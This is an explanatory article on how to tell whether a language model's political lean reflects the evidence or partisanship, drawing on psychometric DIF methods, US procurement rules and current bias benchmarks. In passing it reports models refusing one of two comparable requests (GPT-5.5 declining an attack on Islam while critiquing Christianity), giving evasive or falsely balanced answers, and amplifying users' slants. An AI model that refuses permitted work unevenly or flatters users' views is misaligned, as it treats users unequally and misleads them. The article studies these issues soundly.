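# Telling accuracy from partisanship when a language model's answers lean one way

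## Two reasons a model's answers can lean one way

People ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which politicians told the truth, which policies worked and which country started a war. The answers often favor one party, country or group over its rivals. Researchers and journalists usually call this political bias, but answers can lean one way either because the model is biased or because the evidence leans that way.

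Suppose a model checks 100 claims by politicians of party A and 100 by politicians of party B, and labels 20 of A's claims false and 35 of B's. The model could be accurate, if exactly those claims were false. It could equally be partisan, if each party made 20 false claims and the model labelled all of them false along with 15 of B's true claims. Someone who sees only the two totals cannot tell which happened. The same question arises with real models. The news site Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that several studies had placed the major chatbots slightly left of centre, and that others had found that a model focused on factual accuracy can look politically biased when the facts on a contested issue favour one side.

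We can tell accuracy from partisanship by asking whether an answer would change if the evidence changed, and whether it would change if only the side that benefits changed. For example, a minister from party A might defend the government's record by claiming that unemployment fell last year. An accurate judge who accepts the claim would reject it if the official figures showed a rise, but would still accept it if the figures were the same and party B held office. A partisan judge accepts the claim while it helps A and finds a reason to reject it once it helps B.

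A model's answers show *truth-tracking skew* when they lean one way because the evidence favours one side's claims, and would shift if the evidence changed. They show *viewpoint skew* when the lean depends on which side a claim helps or who makes it, with the evidence held fixed. The evidence must be held fixed because a speaker's identity can itself be evidence. For example, a claim about a company's profits deserves more trust from its auditor than from its advertising department. A model that trusts a source less because of its poor record shows no viewpoint skew, as long as it treats an equally unreliable source on the other side the same way.

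Both definitions describe patterns in answers, not motives. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define ideology similarly in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which compares 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They use the term to mean a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions, which correlations in the training data can produce without anything resembling conviction.

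The two skews can also occur together. Suppose that 28 of B's claims were false, against 20 of A's, and that the model caught all of them but also rejected 7 true claims from B. The totals are again 20 and 35. Of the gap of 15, 8 come from B's additional false claims and 7 from the model's errors. The skews can also cancel. If 35 of B's claims were false and the model labelled only 20 false on each side, the totals would look balanced, but the model would have missed at least 15 of B's false claims. Averages across topics can mislead in a similar way. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the models appeared moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics offset one another.

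A pure value statement, such as "The rich should pay more tax", has no settled true answer, so accuracy can't explain a model's lean towards agreeing with it, and asking whether the model's answer would change with the evidence doesn't help. Asking whether the answer would change if the sides were swapped is still somewhat useful, since one can check whether a model that defends one movement's right to protest would defend a rival movement's. But this can't show which tax policy a neutral model would endorse, if any. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political bias usually means a departure from neutrality instead, and that political scientists avoid the term because neutrality has no clear definition. Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded much the same when it published its own test of even-handedness, which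 Axios quoted as saying that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Anyone testing whether a model's lean tracks the truth therefore has to separate factual questions, value questions and questions that mix the two before counting answers.

### The precedent in educational testing

Designers of school and professional exams faced the same problem decades earlier, with groups of test takers instead of political parties. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for the American test maker Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that when two groups perform differently on a question, they may really differ in the knowledge or skill it tests, or the question may be unfairly creating the difference. For instance, questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for men of similar measured ability. ETS would keep such questions out of a test of general skills,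 but an American history test still has to cover the country's wars.

Psychometricians, who specialize in this kind of measurement, have terms for the problem. An *item* is one question or statement in a test. The *latent trait* is the unobserved quantity the test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of algebra or, in a political questionnaire, ideology. The *focal group* is the group the analyst fears an item may disadvantage, and the *reference group* is the comparison group. *Impact* is a difference between the groups' average scores, which may come entirely from a real difference in the trait. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when people with the same level of the trait but from different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer to an item.

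Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, a university course text, gives the example of an item that 62% of males and 48% of females answer correctly. This 14-percentage-point gap is called impact. To look for differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst compares males and females of equal ability, which in practice usually means people with the same total test score. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, summed up this principle as the need to "compare the comparable". If the gap disappears in this comparison, a difference in ability explains it. If it persists, something about the item makes it easier for one group.

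A test item with a large raw gap between two groups can be less suspect than one with a small gap. Briggs analysed a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 females and 745 males. On one item the males did better by nearly 8 percentage points, but the difference between matched males and females was in the range that ETS treats as negligible. On another item the females led by only 3 points, but the matched comparison showed moderate DIF. The males had scored a little higher on the test overall, so even a small female lead on a single item was out of line with the rest.

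DIF does not prove that an item is unfair. Zieky imagined a licensing exam for nurses on which women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. If every nurse ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the difference. On a test of general knowledge, the same question might be unfair. No statistic can settle whether a question is fair, because that depends on what the question is for. Psychometricians used to call DIF "item bias" and adopted the more neutral name partly because the politics around the subject had grown so heated. The new name also let them report a statistical difference without judging whether the item was fair.

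The same idea applies to a whole test. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test relates to its trait in the same way in every group compared. According to a 2008 review by Schmitt and Kuljanin, quoted in Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Differential Item Functioning*, the condition fails when two people from different populations have the same level of the trait but score differently. A difference in scores between the populations then no longer shows a difference in the trait.

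These definitions need one adjustment for language models. The groups in an exam are made up of people who answer, but in the two-party example only the model answers, so the groups are made up of claims. Impact then corresponds to the gap between 20 and 35, and DIF corresponds to whatever gap remains between A's claims and B's claims when the evidence for them is equally strong. In other designs, several models, or one model in several languages, take the place of the exam candidates, and the original definitions apply more or less unchanged.

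Matching is the hard part, because exam analysts usually match people on their total score, which comes from the same items being checked for bias. Briggs points out that if every item on a test is biased against the focal group, no comparison within the test can tell bias from impact. A model's own answers are a poor basis for matching for the same reason. If a model marks down all of B's claims by the same amount, none of them will stand out from the rest, and an analyst who used the model's stated confidence to measure the evidence would conclude that B had the weaker case. Some judgement about the evidence therefore has to come from outside the model.

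### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US procurement

In the United States, the difference between the two skews now bears on government contracts. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

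Whether a model can satisfy both principles depends on what neutrality means. If it means equal results for both sides, the principles conflict whenever the evidence is lopsided. For example, if 35 of B's claims and 20 of A's are false, a model can reject the same number from each side only by accepting false claims or rejecting true ones. The principles don't conflict if neutrality means the absence of viewpoint skew. The order allows both readings, and the three complaints Trump cited in it are of different kinds. One image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, which is a factual error. Another model had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people in pictures but did so for other races, which is unequal treatment of requests that differ only in the group named. A third had said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to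 stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgement that can't be checked against a known answer. Axios raised the further problem that the order's definition of bias points towards the government's own position on contested issues, including DEI.

Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo of 11 December 2025 also known as M-26-04. He told agencies to put both principles into every new LLM contract and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and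 a summary of the model's training and known risks. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's only example of a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which means asking the model matched questions from opposite sides and comparing the answers. The memo contains no pass mark and no procedure for deciding whether a lopsided result reflects the evidence. Hickok (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

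Some researchers have proposed tests with the order in mind. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request 100 times on behalf of different invented people. They also repeated requests for the same person to measure how much answers vary by chance. They connect consistent answers with both of the order's principles. The connection with truth-seeking is weaker because, as they acknowledge, their benchmark does not check whether the facts are true, so a model that told everybody the same falsehoods would score very well.

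Agencies were still putting the policy into practice in the autumn of 2026, and their approaches differed. In May 2026 guidance, the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote the memo's requirements into its own purchasing. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates and a reminder that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, took a softer approach. In August, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center had urged it to drop the "unbiased AI principles" from its draft terms as ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). The final clause mostly drops them. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that GSA had also removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements, and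 that it now requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure a model answers factually.

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from the agency's existing rules, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause still lets the government run its own automated tests of a model, and Will's report lists "bias" and "truthfulness" separately among the things it may test for. Contractors must also give notice within seven days of any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs or makes them less truthful. An update that corrected more of a model's errors about one party than about the other could raise a crude bias score while making the model more accurate.

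## What current political-bias tests measure

Researchers mainly measure a model's political lean by giving it a questionnaire, comparing its votes with those of real politicians, grading how it handles politically slanted requests, or asking members of the public how slanted its answers seem. None of the main tests scores a model on whether its statements are true, so an accurate model can look biased on almost any of them, though how easily depends on the questions and the scoring.

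### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001. Respondents rate 62 propositions from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the website converts their answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies using the Compass or Pew Research Center surveys have consistently placed large chat models in the libertarian-left quadrant.

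The website keeps its scoring formula secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers and fitted a formula to the resulting coordinates. Eighteen of the propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one end of the scale to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition, and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 points for a social one.

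Most of the propositions concern values, but "Astrology accurately explains many things" is a false factual claim. Every proposition except the one about monopolies affects the score, so the test counts a correct rejection of astrology as ideology and moves the model slightly along the social axis. A single social proposition is worth at most 0.57 points, so this can't explain a large lean.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, criticised the Compass on other grounds. Its makers have published little about how they developed or tested the propositions, several of which are loaded or irrelevant. As an alternative, Faulborn and colleagues took political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models in 30 different ways, three times each, which produced 88,110 answers.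 For each side's statements, they subtracted the share the model disagreed with from the share it agreed with. They then combined the two results:

Score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In an invented example, a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, while it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its net agreement is 0.5 with the left and −0.2 with the right, so it scores −0.35. A model that agreed with everything would score 0, so a general habit of agreeing cancels out.

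Faulborn and colleagues found that the chat models leaned left on both questionnaires, but the Compass exaggerated some models' lean, particularly GPT-3.5's. The choice of statements could even reverse a result. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, but also with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. The models are now old, so their positions matter less than the disagreement between the questionnaires. In defence of the earlier research, Faulborn and colleagues note that the two questionnaires ranked the models in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones.

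The World Values Survey items are less likely to make an accurate model look partisan, because many of them have no true answer. However, two of the ten instructions that Faulborn and colleagues used told the model to judge the "truthfulness" of each statement. It's unclear how an accurate model should answer when asked whether it is true that a strong leader who can ignore parliament is a good thing.

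The wording and format of the request also affect the scores. Debevc and colleagues gave the Compass to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, using 300 configurations for each model and condition. The configurations varied the language (14 in all), instruction, answer format and order of options, among other features. Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When the models answered in free text first, an instruction to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" moved every version tested in the authoritarian direction, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. For comparison, Gemma 3 12B's average economic score was −2.73 with no special role assigned.

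A score near the centre can also mean that the model's answers don't depend on the propositions. With the options in their standard order, a model that always chose the first one would get a clearly authoritarian social score of +4.36. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and their labels in different combinations to cancel out such habits, so a model that answers at random or by position scores in the centre on average. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored there. To find out whether its answers were moderate or unrelated to the propositions, they counted how many of its preferred answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction. The figure was 50%, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% on both axes for Gemma 3 27B.

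These problems make a single run of a questionnaire a poor measure, but the lean is still real. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models leaned libertarian-left even after averaging over all the configurations. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their own survey prompts and compared the answers of 33 models before and after. Agreement averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a fair number of individual answers changed, while the overall positions mostly held. Total scores can still hide odd results on individual items. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical model of individual items.

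Another objection is that people rarely ask a chatbot to pick one of four options. Faulborn and colleagues found that requiring a rating from 1 to 5 shifted the results unpredictably compared with free-text answers. Debevc and colleagues defend forced choice as a baseline because it lets them read the probability of each option without interpreting prose. But a model's position on a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it performs other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant link between that position and a model's errors in classifying political bias in text, though this doesn't rule out a weak link.

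Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tried to test models in a way closer to ordinary use. They asked four models to write things like letters, reports and plots for novels about 60 issues involving the United States or China, with 36,000 prompts per model. Another model then rated each text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". In English, 61% to 67% of each model's texts about US issues were neutral, and 47% to 58% of those about Chinese issues were. The shares shifted when the prompts were in Chinese. The method is more realistic than a questionnaire, but it doesn't measure accuracy any better. For example, one of the issues was the US response to Boeing's safety failures. If that response was poor, an accurate report on it would probably be rated "mostly con".

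### Parliamentary votes

Voting-advice tools, which match voters with parties by asking about current policies, typically contain only 20 to 65 statements, all chosen by experts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) replaces these statements with real motions, and includes every motion voted on in a given period to avoid hand-picking. The researchers collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the persuasive preambles and told each model to vote "for" or "against". Models could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

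One study had language models vote on motions that political parties in three countries had voted on, then scored the models in two ways. The first was the share of motions on which a model voted with each party. The second used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic and cultural scales. The study fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes to place them on the same scales. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The results on the expert scales were more mixed. In the Netherlands, the models were near the centre-left parties on economics, but they scored about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where higher means more traditional and the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2.

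The models were small or old, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini among the strongest, so the results don't describe current systems. As with the questionnaires, rewording the prompt changed some votes, mainly those of the smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

A perfectly accurate model could easily appear partisan on this benchmark. Most motions combine a goal with a prediction that some measure will help achieve it. If one party's predictions were more often correct, a model that favored no party's goals but predicted the measures' effects correctly would agree with that party more often. A tendency to answer "for" can also distort simple agreement rates. If opposition parties vote for more motions than governing parties do, a model with this tendency will resemble the opposition whatever its ideology.

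Chen and colleagues also ran a test that avoids both problems. They attributed the same motion to each party in turn and measured how much the share of "for" votes changed compared with naming no party. The drops were largest and most consistent for right-wing parties, especially with GPT-4o mini. Since the text of the motion stayed the same, better evidence for one side's proposals can't explain the difference. But some models reacted to party names in general. Llama 2 7B became more favourable to motions from nearly every Spanish party, so the useful comparison is between parties rather than with the unattributed version.

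### Grading answers to slanted requests

AI companies have moved from questionnaires towards requests that resemble real use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes sending models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing political perspectives. For example, one request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

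Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude models ran with the instructions they receive on Claude.ai, which include guidance on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so the leading models are now close to the top of the scale.

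The test described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) contains about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for instance, one asks neutrally about the border's role in security and the economy, while another says that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded each answer for five faults:

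- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue selectively
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's test scores political bias from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score zero. Charged liberal questions led to less objective answers than charged conservative ones did. That could be a political asymmetry in the models, or the liberal questions could have been more provocative. The questions also reveal different things about the person asking, so a model may be reacting to the asker as well as to the argument.

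As written, OpenAI's rules protect accurate answers better than Anthropic's do. They don't treat contradicting a user on the facts as dismissing the user's viewpoint, and they count selective coverage as a fault only where there are several legitimate viewpoints. But a grader that wrongly treats a settled question as open will penalise an accurate answer for being one-sided. OpenAI also notes that an answer can be biased even when each fact in it is correct, because the model may have picked only the facts that suit one side.

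In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models treat comparable subjects on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan. They had models argue for and against each subject, then scored the answers for "sentiment consistency", which is whether the two answers use similar tone and framing, and "helpfulness consistency", which is how fully the model engages with each request. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for sentiment consistency and 76% for helpfulness consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47% and 88%. They used two scales because a model can score well on either one alone while still answering badly. A model that hedges everything has a consistent tone but is unhelpful, while one that uncritically adopts whatever position the user suggests is helpful but slants its answers both ways.

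In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead. It's hard to see how the evidence could justify refusing only one of the requests. Differences in content are weaker evidence of bias. Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate criticisms of them need not be equally harsh. Scoring any difference in harshness as bias is valid only if the two subjects deserve equally harsh criticism.

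### Models as graders

Both companies used their own models as graders. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objected to this in the essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, partly because a biased model may be unable to detect its own bias. Hall also reported that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

Anthropic had tried to answer this kind of objection by repeating part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models therefore grade consistently with each other, but they could still share the same mistakes. Llama 4's low score also depends partly on which model does the grading. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of its answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue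 was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

Checking the grader against people is more convincing. Lim and Röttger had trained annotators label 500 answers and chose the model that matched them best. It scored 0.81 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. Phan and colleagues used several leading models as judges and found that they ranked the tested models in the same order, though they differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which reuses Anthropic's rubric, reports that the language of the request can matter too. Even a grader that matched human judgements perfectly would measure only even-handedness or slant, and would need separate information about the facts to judge accuracy.

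### Ratings by the public

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that on 18 of the questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which on average were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

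It seems unlikely that the raters saw a slant only because they mistook accurate answers for left-wing ones. Most of the questions were about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and Democrats saw the slant too. That mistake is much more likely on factual questions. Hall acknowledged that people may not see a correct answer as neutral, and that an answer they do see as neutral may be wrong.

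Asking people to rate accuracy separately might not help much. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on several measures, including fairness, bias and their own approval. The ratings were so strongly correlated that they seemed to reflect a single underlying reaction. Stray and colleagues cite similar findings from research on news, where people's ratings of accuracy correlate with their ratings of fairness and objectivity.

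### Where neutral lies

Whether a model leans left depends on what it is compared with. The centre of the Political Compass is not the average view of the public in any particular country, and its designers have barely changed the test since 2001. If models are compared with real people instead, the result depends on which people. Aldahoul and colleagues found that GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when they compared models with members of Congress, close to the centre of the scale when they used Supreme Court justices, and among the most liberal when they used voters. The questions and the role assigned to the model also changed between these comparisons, so the choice of people isn't the only possible cause of the differences, but there is no special reason to treat any of the three results as the model's true position.

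Paired requests avoid this difficulty because they compare a model's two answers with each other, not with a centre. Stray and colleagues instead define a neutral point for value questions. They first discard any answer if another answer has more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

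Suppose 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of answer P, 68% and 66% approve of answer Q, and 55% of each side approve of answer R. Both sides approve of Q more than R, which rules out R even though its approval is perfectly balanced. Q then beats P because the gap between the two sides is smaller. A bland refusal that both sides dislike equally would lose for the same reason as R.

Stray and colleagues applied this definition to 20 divisive issues, using questions based on real Reddit posts. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best most often. Approval of these answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below people's approval of answers that took their own side. The default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, but those of Grok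 4.1 did not. In the ratings that Hall and colleagues collected in 2025, by contrast, Grok was among the most left-leaning models. The two studies used different model versions, questions and measures, so neither result refutes the other, and the statement that "Grok leans left" conveys little without those details.

Balanced approval is a reasonable goal for value questions, which are the only kind Stray and colleagues included. They would ask, for example, whether people favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. On factual questions, answers would score well if both sides liked them, whether or not they were accurate. Hall's essay describes a 2024 case in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini gave the balanced but absurd answer that it was up to each individual to decide.

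### Arguing for and against a well-supported claim

The tension between equal treatment and accuracy is clearest when the evidence strongly favours one side. For example, the claim that human emissions have caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century is well established but politically divisive in the United States. A tester might ask a model what research supports this claim, and then what research supports the opposite claim, that natural causes are mainly responsible.

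The model can say much more in reply to the first request than to the second. For the first, it can point out, for example, that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. For the second, it can say that natural factors affect temperatures from year to year, but it should add that the sun's output has not risen in a way that could explain the warming trend. The answers are unequal but accurate, and the imbalance is a truth-tracking skew because it would reverse if the evidence did.

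Anthropic's definition of even-handedness includes similar strength of evidence, so a grader who applied it literally would mark this pair down. The model could score higher by exaggerating the case for natural causes or leaving out some of the evidence for human ones, but either change would make its answers less accurate.

This could significantly affect a total score. Anthropic's test includes requests such as asking what research backs up a position. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,350 pairs asked for evidence about claims as lopsided as this one. If two models passed every other pair, one that failed these 100 because it answered accurately would score about 93%, while one that invented a balance would score 100%. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't show that accuracy explains GPT-5's lower score, but the score alone can't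 rule it out.

The conflict largely disappears if the user openly asks for advocacy. If two users request speeches for opposite sides of a school debate, the model can put the same effort and willingness to argue into both, make them equally long and well organised, and keep both free of false statements. The speech for natural causes might emphasise how sparse the early temperature records are and how uncertain scientists remain about exactly how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide produces. It will probably be the weaker speech, but the user asked for one side and knows that the other exists. If the model refused only this request, or filled only this speech with disclaimers, it would be treating the two users unequally. A fair grader would compare effort and willingness across the pair and check the facts separately, without expecting the evidence to be equally strong.

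Some newer tests set different standards for different kinds of requests. Under *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI answers about the news, a model should argue one side when asked to, correct false premises without overcorrecting, and give balanced answers to questions about values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a separate category for purely factual questions. Under such rules, the debate speeches and the questions about research would be scored separately. But someone must first decide which category a request belongs to and whether its premise is false.

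## Sorting the questions and fixing the answer key

A tester can attribute a lopsided result to accuracy only after deciding the accurate answer to each item. In the two-party example, suppose each party made 20 false claims, but the answer key lists 35 for B. An accurate model would look lenient towards B, and a model that made the same errors as the key would get a perfect score. Some tests can detect unequal treatment without a key by comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same question, but they still need a key to show which answer was wrong.

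### Three kinds of question

"Joe Biden won more electoral votes than Donald Trump in 2020" is a settled fact. Some politicians deny it, but a question is settled when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. "A $15 federal minimum wage would reduce employment among low-paid workers" is a disputed empirical claim. It is either true or false, but economists who have studied the evidence disagree about which. "Every full-time worker deserves a living wage" is a value judgement.

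Each kind of question needs its own scoring. An answer about a settled fact is right or wrong. An accurate answer to a disputed question describes the state of the evidence, so a flat yes and a flat no are both errors, and the tester can count how often the model is overconfident in each side's favour. Value judgements should get no accuracy score, and paired requests or balanced approval suit them better.

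Many political statements mix settled facts, open empirical questions and value judgements. One example is "The tax cut unfairly rewarded the rich and did nothing for growth". How much of the money went to rich households is largely a matter of record, economists may well disagree about the effect on growth, and whether the result was unfair is a value judgement. If a model rejects the whole statement, a tester can't tell which part it rejected, so the tester should ask about each part separately.

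Mixing different kinds of questions can also distort a comparison between sides. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that models were particularly weak at checking factual statements. If one party's items were mostly factual and the other's mostly opinions, a model could make more errors about the first party for that reason alone.

The sorting can be partisan. A tester can protect a false claim by labeling it disputed, or treat a contested finding as settled. Testers can best guard against this by writing down what counts as settled before looking at which side each item helps, and then applying the same standard to both sides. Correct figures can also go out of date. *NewsBench* gives its human raters the date of each answer so that they can judge it by the information available at the time.

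### Where an answer key can come from

Official statistics are the easiest source to use because anyone can look them up and they usually come with a definition and a date. But they cover only what governments measure, and two series with similar names can lead to opposite answers. They also won't persuade people who distrust the agency that publishes them, which is a serious problem when the question is whether a government is telling the truth.

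Scientific assessments, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, weigh whole bodies of research and attach a level of confidence to their findings, so they are useful for disputed questions as well as settled ones. But they take years to produce and rarely address the exact claim a politician made. People who think a field's researchers all share the same politics will probably reject its assessments too.

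Professional fact-checkers address exact claims and publish their reasons. Reusing their archives costs almost nothing. Their verdicts are least persuasive to conservatives who believe that fact-checkers unfairly target the right.

A politically balanced panel answers that objection more directly. *NewsBench* used experts with different professional and intellectual outlooks. At least two of them labeled each test item, and disagreements went to a more senior expert. The panel was too expensive to use continually, so the developers tuned AI judges to imitate it.

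Even a balanced panel has to adopt rules that outsiders may reject. Under the *NewsBench* rules, Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled, like Russia's RT, but the BBC does not. When new experts applied the definition to fresh examples, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, down from 0.93 during development. Raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark ambiguous claims true. This rule is defensible, but it favours whichever side makes more ambiguous claims.

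Researchers can also recruit the panel only from the side that objects, as some have done with Republican-only panels. If Republicans who suspect a model of bias also judge more of their own party's claims false, other Republicans will find the result hard to dismiss. If they don't, the result is ambiguous because either the model or the panel could be biased, and Democrats have little reason to accept the panel's view.

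A tester can avoid writing an answer key by asking the model for forecasts, such as the probability that unemployment will exceed 5% next December, and checking them against what happens. The model can't have memorised the answer, and few people will dispute the outcome. But the wait may be long, and the tester needs many questions because one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. Forecasts also leave most causal claims unresolved. A rise in unemployment wouldn't settle the partisan dispute over which party's policy caused it.

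### Reproducing PolitiFact's verdicts

Researchers often use PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes it as a routine benchmark for automated fact-checking.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to choose PolitiFact's label for more than 6,000 claims. Without outside information, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1. Built-in reasoning added 0.06 on average, while web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best setup reached 0.90.

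But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and when the researchers supplied six summaries per claim, the right one was among them 98% of the time. The score of 0.90 therefore shows only that a model can find and copy a verdict, not that it can reach one by itself. Web search raises the same problem, because even without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers.

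These models are now old, and six labels are much harder to match than two. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a newer and simpler comparison. GPT-5.4 rated how misleading each of 2,159 PolitiFact claims was, and the researchers chose a cut-off to separate true from false. The model correctly flagged 90.8% of the false or mostly false claims but accepted only 65.7% of the true or mostly true ones. Since 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, it classified about 88% of all claims correctly, slightly fewer than if it had called every claim misleading. Agreement can be lower still on harder, more current material. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites 57.9% agreement between Grok-3 and professional fact-checkers on the same social media posts.

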